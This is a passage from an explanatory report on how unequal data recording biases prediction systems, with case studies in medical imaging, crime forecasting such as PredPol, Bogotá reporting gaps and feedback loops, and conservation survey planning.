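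Gulamali and colleagues tested this advice on chest X-rays from Black and White patients. Following it with a standard image model reduced the gap in AUC between the two groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the gap narrowed but both groups did worse, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have counted the result as a success. The AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients.

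The gains were much smaller with a vision transformer, a more powerful type of image model. For four of the nine diagnoses, the audit recommended keeping the existing mix of patients, so nothing changed. Accuracy for pneumonia rose from 0.771 to 0.784 for Black patients, with no loss for White patients. For pneumothorax, or air around the lung, accuracy fell slightly in both groups.

For some diagnoses, changing the model narrowed the gap between Black and White patients more than changing the data did. Before any rebalancing, the transformer's AUC for atelectasis was about 0.85 in both groups. But for pneumothorax it was 0.82 for White patients and 0.74 for Black patients, so a stronger model does not reliably close the gaps.

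The team also applied the audit to a national US health survey, where the label was death. Deaths are recorded far more completely than diagnoses, so this label is much less affected by unequal access to care. The audit supported predicting death within five years instead of one, and collecting more data on Black participants. Together, these changes reduced the gap in AUC by up to 80%. However, this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the two models predicted different outcomes. A program meant to help people at immediate risk cannot switch to a five-year outcome just because it is easier to predict equally well across groups.

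Collecting more records works only if the new labels are correct. If doctors underdiagnose a group, ten times as many records from that group will contain ten times as many missed diagnoses. Gulamali and colleagues could not check the X-ray labels for missed diagnoses because they had no better source to compare them with. People who never get an X-ray would still be missing from the data, and some may refuse targeted collection because of past mistreatment by medical researchers.

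### Clinical notes and large pretrained models

A language model can read doctors' notes as well as coded diagnoses, so it may find needs that the codes omit. Zink and colleagues suggest notes as a possible source of information on patients' access to care, but they cite a study of primary care in which notes often omitted problems that patients had raised. To find those problems, a model would need a recording of the visit or a separate report from the patient.

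Training on more data does not solve the problem of selective labels either. The three ECG models that ranked untested patients worse than chance were all foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to a particular task. One was trained on more than 10 million recordings. The models failed because they were adapted using outcomes only from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. A language model adapted to predict recorded diagnoses could fail in the same way, so it needs the same check on untested patients.

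### Testing a score on well-recorded patients

A health service can test how missing data affects who gets into a program by using the records of people who have had regular checkups and complete blood tests for several years. An analyst deletes visits and test results until these records resemble those of patients with poor access to care, retrains the scoring model, and counts how many seriously ill people would lose their place in the program.

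The analyst should repeat the test with each remedy being considered. If imputation restores most of the lost places and a new label restores few, that is a reason to start with imputation, at least for people who resemble the well-recorded patients. But patients with regular checkups may have milder illness than people who have gone years without care, because checkups let doctors catch it early. The test could then understate how many seriously ill people the score misses. To find out, the service would have to examine some of the people who seldom come in.

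## Finding and fixing reporting gaps in crime data

A patient ranked too low for an extra-care program goes without help. A patrol forecast can do harm by ranking an area either too low or too high, because patrols bring both protection and enforcement. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, found that extra patrols cut serious violent crime by about a quarter in the small areas that received them. They also cite evidence that frequent stops, summonses and arrests for minor offenses harm residents' health and their relations with the police.

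Undervaluing an area here means sending it fewer patrols than its crime warrants. Because a police force has a limited number of officers, a forecast that assigns too few to one district usually assigns too many to another. The first district loses protection, and residents of the second may face stops and arrests that people elsewhere avoid for the same behavior.

### Two routes into the records

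Reported incidents are crimes that residents tell the police about, and discovered incidents are crimes that officers find themselves. The recording rate for reported incidents depends mostly on residents, while the rate for discovered incidents depends on where officers go and what they do there.

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene about 6%. These shares vary with the type of crime. A burglary has a victim who may call the police, but the people involved in a drug sale rarely want to, so most drug crimes in a police database are ones that officers discovered themselves.

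An audit should start by separating the records by type of crime and by whether someone reported the incident or police discovered it. Correcting the count of reported incidents requires an outside estimate of how many victims report, while correcting the count of discovered incidents requires a log of where officers have been.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how unequal reporting by victims affects a crime forecast that excludes crimes discovered by officers. They used a survey in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce asks roughly 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and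 the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

The experiment works like the degrade-and-rerun test from conservation planning. The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey's victimization rates, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one model on all the crimes and another on the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometer grid squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city.

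Both models resembled PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other cities have used. In its simplest form, PredPol's forecast for a cell is

background rate + Σ θω*e*^(−ω × time since each past incident),

where θ is the number of further incidents that one incident is expected to trigger, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. An unreported burglary lowers the forecast in two ways, since it is missing from the background rate and adds nothing to the sum.

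The table shows four districts. The last column gives the lowest true crime rate at which the model trained on reports would pick a cell, averaged over days and runs. Only the ratios in that column matter, because the simulation scaled down the population.

| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | True crime needed for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
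| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

With all crimes included, the hot spot threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. With only reported crimes included, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a cell in Kennedy to qualify as a hot spot. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the city but received only 20.4% of its true number of hot spots. Kennedy received 126.1% of its true number, or about three cells too many each day.

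Usaquén's loss is out of proportion to its reporting rate, which was a little over half the district average of 22.7%. The likely reason is that only the 50 highest-ranked cells get extra patrols. A cell that drops from fortieth place to sixtieth loses all its extra patrols, even though its forecast may have changed only slightly.

A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so a different forecasting method would probably not have helped. An analyst also could not have guessed the reporting rates from income. Ciudad Bolívar, one of Bogotá's poorest districts, had a reporting rate of 17%, which was higher than the rate in Usaquén, one of the wealthiest. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate was low partly because it had more burglary and theft, which victims may consider less serious. They also cite a US study in which Black victims of assaults by Black offenders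 were more likely to report than victims in other racial pairings.

### Correcting forecasts with victim surveys

If a survey gives the reporting rate in each district, the obvious correction is to divide each district's forecasts by its rate. When Akpinar and colleagues did this, the number of predicted hot spots in most districts came close to the true number, but the model often picked the wrong cells within those districts.

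Low reporting makes the ranking of cells within a district unreliable, and dividing every forecast in the district by the same number cannot change that ranking. Suppose one cell has 20 crimes and another has 15, and victims report each crime with a probability of 13%. The first cell will have more reports only 53% of the time. The second will have more 28% of the time, and otherwise they will tie.

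A correction for each cell would require a reporting rate for each cell, and the survey is far too small for that. If its 10,000 participants were spread evenly over the city's nearly 900 cells, each cell would have about 11, of whom one or two might have been victims. Even the district rates are uncertain. If Usaquén supplied a nineteenth of the sample, its rate is based on about 95 victims, and the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 20%. Because the correction divides the forecast by the reporting rate, using 6% instead of 20% would make the corrected forecast more than three times as high.

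Few places have even this much data. The US National Crime Victimization Survey covers about 95,000 households, but its reporting rates are available only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crime happened, so a suburban commuter robbed downtown counts toward the suburb's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues recommend asking for both locations. Victim surveys can't measure crimes such as drug sales, which have no victim to interview.

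Planners can reasonably use a survey like Bogotá's to decide how many patrols each district should get. They need other evidence, such as the knowledge of local officers and residents, to choose streets within a district.

Police records may help show where to run a survey. In *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) divided Mexico City into 1,058 areas and analyzed more than 1.8 million crime records. Their method groups areas with similar records, then flags any area whose mix and timing of reports differ from the rest of its group. They do not treat a flag as proof of under-reporting, because police records alone are not enough to distinguish unreported crime from low crime. The method could also miss a whole group of areas that under-report in the same way, since each would look normal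 beside the others.

### How patrols create their own evidence

Incidents that officers discover cause a problem that unequal reporting does not, because the forecast affects which crimes officers find. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in 2016 by running PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods, although estimates based on public health surveys and census data suggested that drug use was much more widespread across the city. Lum describes the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

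These estimates assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. Police looking for street dealing instead of private use might have had some reason to concentrate on fewer places. But police records could not have shown whether they were right, because officers seldom looked in other places and so found few drug crimes there.

PredPol's makers replied that the company does not use drug offenses or arrests. The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not use the company's predictions. The study shows what such an algorithm does with incidents that police discover themselves, so it is relevant to any force that includes them in its data. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the study's data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. Those reports can still include such incidents, because an officer who discovers a drug crime also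 files a report.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the feedback loop with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and their numbers stand for the crimes on record. Each day the force does the following:

1. It draws a ball at random, notes the color and puts the ball back.
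2. It sends the officer to the matching area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, it adds another ball of that color.

Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B, and these rates match the true levels of crime. If patrols followed crime, A would get 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. Let *p* be A's current share of the balls. A day adds a red ball with probability 0.10*p* and a black ball with probability 0.11(1 − *p*), so A's expected share of new balls is

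0.10*p* / (0.10*p* + 0.11(1 − *p*)).

The denominator is larger than 0.10 whenever B gets any patrols, so this share is always smaller than *p*. If A starts with half the balls, it gets 47.6% of the new ones, which is the right share. But once A has 47.6% of the balls, it gets only 45.2% of the next ones. In the long run its share falls to zero, and the officer goes only to B.

Reaching the long-run result can take a very long time when the rates are this close. Starting from ten balls of each color and ignoring random variation, A would still have about 36% of the balls after 10,000 discovered crimes. Larger differences in crime rates speed up the process. Deleting old records does too, because each new crime then makes up a larger share of the data.

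If the two areas have equal crime, the outcome depends on the starting records and on luck. A's share of the urn settles at a random value whose average equals its starting share. A police force that began with three times as many records from A as from B would, on average, keep sending three-quarters of its patrols to A, and more patrolling would not correct this.

### Removing the effect of patrols

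The urn goes wrong because an area's discoveries depend on its crime and also on its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues remove the second influence by discarding some of the discoveries. If A gets a share *p* of the patrols, the police keep each crime discovered in A with probability 1 − *p* and each crime discovered in B with probability *p*. With crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the expected numbers of crimes kept per day are

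- in A, *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*);
- in B, (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*.

Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels when the police compare the areas, leaving λ_A to λ_B.

Suppose areas A and B both have a 10% crime rate, and an officer patrols A for 900 days and B for 100. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B leaves nine in each, so the remaining data correctly show equal crime.

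Inverse-probability weighting achieves the same result without discarding any data. Dividing 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 gives 100 for each area. For both methods, the police need to know where officers actually went, which may differ from the plan. In Pittsburgh, the plan was 45 minutes a day at each hot spot, but officers averaged 35.5. As with target-group background for species records, the police cannot calculate the correction for a place that nobody visits.

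Ensign and colleagues tested the repair with the Oakland data. They compared the region that had the most recorded drug crimes (609) to the region with the second most (379) and to a randomly chosen region (7). Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. The table shows the share of patrols that the busiest region would receive in the urn model. The figures for mixed data come from the researchers' long-run formula, with reported and discovered incidents weighted equally.

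| Busiest region compared with | Correct share | Discovered incidents only | Reported and discovered incidents | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% | About 56.7% |
| Random region | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% | About 61.0% |

Reported incidents limit the feedback because they still come from places that officers do not visit. In the urn model, they reduce the error from 43 percentage points to about three in the first comparison. The researchers also simulated a year of PredPol 300 times. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct level, and it remained prone to feedback even with many reported incidents. When the researchers filtered the discovered incidents before the program received them, the shares fluctuated around the correct level. This repair is practical for a police force that buys its software because it does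 not require access to the vendor's code.

### Where the repair fails

The figures for mixed and repaired data assume that residents report crimes at the same rate everywhere. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 40 in one and 20 in the other. The repair does not change reported incidents, so if patrols were assigned using a forecast based on them, the first area would still get two-thirds of the patrols. Discarding or reweighting the discovered incidents cannot correct this, because patrols did not cause the difference in reporting.

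The repair also assumes that a day of patrol uncovers the same share of crime everywhere. If officers search twice as many people per day in one neighborhood as in another, they may discover twice as many drug crimes there. Correcting for patrol time would leave that difference in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may not work when reported and discovered incidents don't track actual crime.

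Patrols can affect reporting too. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighborhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. They also cite evidence that people stopped by police are less likely to report later crimes. Aggressive patrols could therefore lower an area's reported crime, and so its rank, while its residents become less safe.

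Successful patrols can also lower an area's rank. If they deter burglars, fewer people report burglaries, and the forecast may lead the police force to move officers elsewhere even though the patrols are working. Feedback can therefore disperse patrols as well as concentrate them, and the force cannot predict from the software alone which will happen.

### The Los Angeles field trial

A field trial can show what happens when officers follow a forecast. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed arrests from a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, assigned at random each day, and the officers did not know which.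 The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions stayed the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but its boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

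This is useful evidence that switching from an analyst's map to this algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in who was arrested. It does not show that the arrests were fair, because they could have had the same bias on days when police used the analyst's map and days when they used the algorithm. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders carried out the research and argued that the software did no worse than human analysts.

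The trial also measured only arrests, which result from about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. They think it improbable that these stops and searches increased when arrests did not, but the trial's data cannot rule it out.

The trial also could not measure slow feedback. Both kinds of map covered the same divisions on different days, so any changes patrols made to the crime records would have affected both. The forecasts used reported crime, which limits the kind of feedback found in Oakland but does not solve the problem found in Bogotá. If residents of one neighborhood seldom reported burglaries, the algorithm and the analyst would both have underestimated the risk there.

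The benefit is also uncertain. With an average amount of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as a statistically significant advantage over the analysts' maps. But Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original trial, write that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

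### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, the simpler practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. They simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. One version of hot-spot policing used the past month's records and another used about a year's. They ran each method in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

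Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did better on most measures. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in average share of patrols in five settings, and the smallest gap between them in patrols relative to crime in six.

But PredPol's patrols became more unequal across neighborhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with a month of records and three with a year. By the last day, hot-spot policing with a year of records detected the most crime in six settings. A longer simulation might therefore have reversed the ranking, but the researchers did not run one.

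The direction of the racial gap depended on which crime records were used. With aggravated assault records, nearly all the neighborhoods that most often received too many patrols were Black. With records of all crimes, PredPol most often sent too many patrols to White neighborhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton. A police force cannot assume that the bias found in Oakland will take the same form elsewhere.

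Some of the simulation's assumptions limit these findings. It treats the police database as a complete record of crime, so its measure of whether patrols were fair leaves out unrecorded crimes. It also applies the same reporting rate, 40%, to every neighborhood. Equal reporting does not change how neighborhoods rank, so the simulation tests feedback but not the unequal reporting that distorted the Bogotá forecasts.

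The third assumption probably exaggerates the feedback. In the simulation, each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighborhood, so four officers would detect 94% of crimes. Real patrols detect much less, judging by the 6% of crime reports that come from police at the scene. With weaker detection, bias might grow more slowly than in the simulation, particularly for crimes that residents often report.

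### Models that estimate the reporting rate

Some developers try to correct for under-reporting inside the forecasting model. Wu and Frias-Martinez use two neural networks, one for true crime and one for the reporting rate, and train them together so that

true crime × reporting rate = reported crime.

The first network receives past crimes and data on people's movements. The second receives census data, which for property crime includes poverty and unemployment. The final forecast uses only the first network, whose output should represent crime whether or not anyone reports it.

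Tests of the model used 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. They compared predictions for White residents with those for three minority groups, using four measures of fairness. The correction reduced the gap by more than 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% of those for violent crime. A standard accuracy score fell in seven of the eight combinations of city and crime type. For property crime in Minneapolis, it fell from 0.543 to 0.444.

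It is hard to tell from these results whether the estimates of true crime improved. Accuracy was scored against reported crime, so correct forecasts of unreported burglaries would count as errors. Most of the fairness measures also used reported crime as the truth.

The recording rate cannot be determined from counts alone, so the model's estimate depends on the designers' decision to use census data to estimate reporting but not crime. If poverty affects both, the model will fail to separate the two effects. The first network's data on past crimes includes only reported crimes, so the reporting gap may carry over into its estimate of true crime.

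US research cited by Akpinar and colleagues gives further reason for doubt. It links neighborhood disadvantage to lower reporting of simple assault but not of robbery or aggravated assault. The model nevertheless uses poverty to estimate the reporting rate for violent crimes, and its violent crime category includes robbery and aggravated assault but not simple assault.

Wu and Frias-Martinez attribute much of the gain in fairness to fewer false alarms in areas where minority groups live. This is puzzling because, if residents of those areas under-report crime, correcting for it should usually raise the forecasts there. The model may have improved a fairness score without accounting for unreported crimes. A police force should not rely on such a correction until it has compared the estimated reporting rates with a local victim survey.

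### Forecasting only serious crimes

Another option is to forecast only crimes whose recording depends little on where officers patrol. The Pittsburgh program used homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, leaving out domestic incidents. Each week it chose 36 small hot spots, covering 0.5% of the city. It chose half using an average of the past year's crimes and half using a neural network designed to detect temporary increases. The temporary hot spots spread patrols more widely, covering 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for those based on the average.

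Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each of the city's six police zones in half and alternated extra patrols between the halves every week. Over 12 months, hot spots with extra patrols had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than those without, a reduction of 25.3%. Officers made only four arrests during or just after more than 24,000 patrols. The department told them to talk with residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offenses, so the result may not apply where officers patrol more aggressively. The researchers call for further studies of how more frequent police contact affects residents.

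Restricting the forecast in this way reduces feedback but does not fill reporting gaps. Akpinar and colleagues cite US survey figures for 2018 in which victims reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults and only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. If those rates vary between neighborhoods, a forecast will underestimate serious crime in some of them. The Pittsburgh forecasts also used only what people told the police, as the researchers acknowledge.

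Police almost always learn of homicides, but homicides are too rare to guide patrols by themselves. Pittsburgh had 37 in the study year, an average of about six per police zone. Restricting the forecast to certain crimes also gives every other crime a weight of zero. That makes sense for patrols meant to prevent serious violence, but it would be a poor choice for a program meant to reduce burglary.

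### Ending use, and the systems of 2026

A police force can also stop using forecasts, but the effect depends on what replaces them. Analysts' maps and hot-spot policing draw on the same records, and in the Baltimore simulation hot-spot policing developed similar biases. If a city drops the software and keeps its old patrol maps, neighborhoods that under-report crime will remain undervalued. If it stops directing patrols to high-crime places, it may lose reductions in violence like those in Pittsburgh.

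The case for ending use of a crime forecasting system is strongest when the system relies on incidents that police discover themselves and the police have no reliable patrol logs, because nobody can correct for the feedback between patrols and recorded crime. The case is weaker when forecasts use crimes that residents often report, a survey provides rough reporting rates, and officers mainly deter crime by being present.

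Outsiders often cannot tell which description fits. Akpinar and colleagues cite case studies in which researchers could not find out what data a police department's system had used. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore police began using predictive models around 2018 and criticize the city for not first evaluating how the models would perform there over time.

The term "predictive policing" also covers very different systems. This may be one reason why R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) calls predictive policing one of the most frequently misunderstood strategies. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report on US Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

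Surveys of reporting by district would not correct a system like this, because it selects people. If its developers trained it on the results of past searches, it would have the selective labels problem, because nobody learns what searches of the drivers who were not searched would have found. Weighting the results would require knowing each driver's chance of being stopped, which depends partly on what officers noticed at the roadside and never wrote down.

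## Deciding whether to collect more data before acting

Many of the remedies so far need data that nobody has collected, such as a structured plant survey, test results for people who seldom see a doctor, or victim interviews in every district. Collecting them uses money that could pay for land, nurses or patrols, and a forest may disappear while botanists are still listing its species. Mongabay's *Conservation collects more data than ever. What is it for* (2026) describes a paper that lists fifteen reasons for monitoring, including securing funds and building public support. Data meant to improve a decision should be judged by how much they would improve it.

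### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Suppose an agency can buy one of two sites. Site A is worth 60 points. Site B is worth 90 with probability 0.4 and 30 with probability 0.6, which gives a mean of 54. Without a survey, the agency should buy A and get 60. A perfect survey would let it buy B when B is worth 90 and A when it isn't, for an expected value of

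0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72.

The survey is therefore worth at most 12 points. If the agency normally pays $10,000 per point, it should spend no more than $120,000 on finding out about B.

Real surveys can be wrong. One that classifies B correctly 80% of the time raises the expected value to 66, a gain of 6 points. One that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favorable result would leave B's expected value no higher than A's. Delay also reduces the gain. If both sites lose 10% of their value during a perfect survey, the survey is worth 4.8 points instead of 12. If they lose a sixth of their value, it is worth nothing.

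Uncertainty alone does not make a survey worthwhile. If A were worth 95, nobody would need to survey B, even though B's value would be just as uncertain.

A system that always picks the highest estimate will pick A every time and never collect data on B. This matters most when the choice recurs. Suppose the agency leases one site a year for ten years, and a year at B shows its true value. Leasing A throughout yields 600 points. Leasing B first yields an expected 54 points that year and 72 in each of the other nine, or 702 in total. Exploration means giving up some value now to learn more, and exploitation means acting on current estimates.

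An objective that uses only the mean gives the survey no value. With B entered as 54, the expected survey result is also 54, so A still ranks higher. To account for the benefit of a survey, designers have to give the optimizer B's possible values and their probabilities, and include surveying among the actions it can choose.

### Many sites and one budget

*When to monitor and when to act* (Bennett, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to agencies that choose among many sites. In the paper's example, based on approximate costs in southern Ontario, an agency has $40,000 to protect a threatened plant. Protecting a one-hectare parcel for 20 years costs $5,000. The plant has a 50% chance of growing on each of ten parcels and a 10% chance on each of ten others.

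If the agency acts at once, it can protect eight of the likelier parcels, four of which should have the plant. Surveying all 20 parcels costs $10,000 and leaves enough money to protect six. The survey detects the plant 80% of the time, so on average it finds 4.8 of the six occurrences. The agency spends the remaining money on parcels where the survey found nothing, each of which still has a one-in-six chance of having the plant. On average, it protects five occurrences, one more than without the survey, on two fewer parcels.

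That figure is slightly too high because it uses averages. About one time in six, the survey will find more than six occurrences, which is more than the agency can afford to protect. Allowing for this lowers the expected total to about 4.8, still better than four. Surveying only the ten parcels where occurrences are more likely would give about 4.5.

The survey helps because the agency can use the results to move its money to a better parcel. The survey looks worthless if each parcel is considered separately, because a parcel with a 50% chance is worth protecting whatever the survey finds when the only alternative is to protect nothing. In the calculation that uses averages, the survey's advantage disappears if the chance of detection falls below 50% or the survey costs more than $1,000 per parcel.

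In a second example, monitoring delays action. An agency can manage 17 of 20 threatened species but is unsure how threatened each one is. Another round of monitoring would improve its choice, but each endangered species would have a 10% chance of dying out in the meantime. Bennett and colleagues give two points for managing an endangered species and one for a threatened one. Acting at once scores 17, and monitoring first scores 18.2 even after the expected loss of half a species. If the agency could manage all 20, monitoring would not change its choice, and the delay would only risk extinctions.

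These calculations use probabilities estimated before the survey, and uneven coverage makes those estimates unreliable. Suppose the ten unlikely parcels are remote, and the true chance of finding the plant there is 30%, three times what a model trained near roads predicts. The survey's advantage would then be roughly twice as large as the agency calculated. A bias that lowers a place's score can also lower the apparent value of surveying it, so an agency should repeat the calculation with higher probabilities for places where nobody has looked. Bennett and colleagues note that their method leaves out the chance of discovering a threat that nobody had suspected.

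### When more data did not improve plans

Simulations based on real survey data show mixed results from extra surveys. In the Australian fish study described earlier, Hermoso and colleagues found that extra data made the maps much better but the plans less efficient. The share of species whose maps had an AUC above 0.9 rose from 2% when the maps used 15% of the surveyed areas to 26% when they used 85%. With more data, the planning program overlooked fewer places where a species lived, but there was no significant fall in how often it counted a species as present in a reserve where it was absent. Leaving out the species with the least accurate maps did not reduce either error.

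The study concludes that buying data may not always be the best strategy. That warning is fair, but an agency that wants to protect the rare fish missing from the data-poor plans would accept some loss of efficiency. The study also did not estimate what the surveys cost, so it cannot show whether spending the money on land would have done more good.

Choosing survey sites systematically may not improve conservation planning. Hermoso, Kennard and Linke (2015), in *Evaluating the costs and benefits of systematic data acquisition for conservation assessments*, compared two systematic designs with random sampling, again using freshwater fish in northern Australia. The systematic designs were more effective at finding new species, but they did not reduce planning errors for rare species or make planning more cost-effective. One likely reason is that finding a species once does not show where else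 it lives.

The first data collected may be far more useful than later data. Grantham, Moilanen and colleagues (2008), in *Diminishing return on investment for biodiversity data in conservation planning*, estimated how much protea data a given sum would buy in South Africa, then simulated habitat protection and loss over time. Priorities improved little after the first $100,000 of survey spending, although the full data set cost at least 25 times as much. This fits the earlier finding that a random 60% of the Protea Atlas contained nearly every species. Neither result implies that $100,000 spent only on roadside surveys would work as well.

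### Habitat lost during a survey

The habitat lost during a survey can matter more than the survey's fees. In a 20-year simulation that also used the protea data and started with no records, surveying for more than two years before protecting land rarely improved the result. When the survey delayed protection long enough, the agency could sometimes have done better by protecting land immediately, using an ordinary habitat map.

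An invented example shows how the rate of loss determines the best time to stop. Suppose a map identifies half of a species' habitat at the start and improves with each year of surveying, so that after *t* years it identifies a share 1 − 0.5*e*^(−0.3*t*). Meanwhile, habitat disappears at a rate δ, which leaves *e*^(−δ*t*) of it. The share that the agency can protect is the product of the two, and it is largest when

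*t* = ln((0.3 + δ) / 2δ) / 0.3.

If the loss is 2% a year, the agency should survey for about seven years. At 10%, it should survey for a little over two years, and at 30% or more it should not survey at all.

In *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters*, Martin, Camaclang and colleagues applied a more realistic model to the northern abalone, a sea snail that poachers take off the coast of British Columbia. Each year in the model, managers either survey habitat or protect the best identified so far, and protection cuts poaching there by 75%. The researchers simulated 50 years under five assumptions about how fast surveys improve the map. When poachers took 10 to 30% of the snails each year, managers did best to start protection after three to seven years if they learned quickly, and after 10 to 14 if they learned slowly. At 40%, managers had almost no time to survey, and at 50% the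 population collapsed whatever they did.

Camaclang, Chadès and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the optimal amount of time to spend learning*, reached a similar conclusion for koalas and abalone. A short survey is best when habitat is being lost quickly, regardless of how knowledge grows. When loss is slow, the best survey length depends more on the learning curve and on how much non-habitat the agency is willing to protect by mistake.

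The abalone model makes delay look more harmful than it needs to be, because its managers must finish surveying before they protect anything. A real agency can temporarily protect the most likely habitat while it surveys other areas. But long delays are common in practice. By 2015, Canada had legally identified critical habitat for only 13% of its listed species, and Australia, where the law makes this optional, had done so for less than 1%.

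### Surveying once or repeatedly

The simulations that introduced CAPTAIN compared a single survey with repeated ones. Silvestro and colleagues ran each policy in 250 simulated worlds where climate and human disturbance changed over time, and measured the results against a policy that protected areas at random.

| Monitoring | Species saved, compared with random protection | Simulations that beat random protection |
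|---|---|---|
| Full counts at every step | 26% more | 97.2% |
| Volunteer lists at every step, with errors | 24.9% more | 97.2% |
| Full counts once, at the start, with no errors | 20% more | 91.2% |

Repeated species lists that contained errors did better than one perfect count, because the perfect count went out of date. This is a good argument for regular monitoring where habitats are changing fast. An old-growth forest whose trees change little over decades would probably benefit less.

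Unlike real volunteers, the simulated ones reported on every cell, so the experiment tested the effect of mistaken records but not of places that nobody visits. The researchers set the same monitoring cost for every policy, so the results do not show whether repeated surveys are worth the expense. They also fixed the monitoring schedule in advance, and CAPTAIN learned only which areas to protect.

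### Records that already exist

Museums hold many records missing from public databases, and adding them requires no new fieldwork. Blades, Ronquillo and Hortal (2025), in *Mobilisation of Data From Natural History Collections Can Increase the Quality*, measured the gain from adding such records for *Catharsius*, a genus of large dung beetles, across mainland sub-Saharan Africa. They combined GBIF's records with those a taxonomist had compiled from collections.

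| | GBIF alone | With collection records |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 50 | 146 |
| 100-kilometer cells with enough data to estimate completeness, out of 1,867 | 94 | 314 |
| Well-sampled cells | 5 | 23 |
| Climate types in well-sampled cells, out of 33 | 4 | 12 |

Adding the collection records raised the number of cells with enough data in Central and Western Africa from two to 111. It also showed that one cell in Central Africa, which had looked nearly complete in GBIF's data, was not.

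These are large gains for a small group of insects, but almost 99% of the cells are still not well sampled, and the well-sampled ones overrepresent moderate and cool temperatures. The study measured coverage but did not test whether the new records would change a conservation plan. The work was also slow because it depended on a multiyear revision of the genus. Old specimens may also come from habitat that no longer exists. Still, an agency whose plan leaves out nearly two-thirds of a group's known species has good reason to check the museums before paying for fieldwork.

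### Choosing where to collect

The common rule of sending surveyors to the largest gap can waste money on a survey that cannot change the decision. Suppose there is a third site, C, that nobody has visited and that could be worth anything from 0 to 55. C has the largest gap, but A is worth 60, so no result from C would change the decision. Surveying B is a better use of the money.

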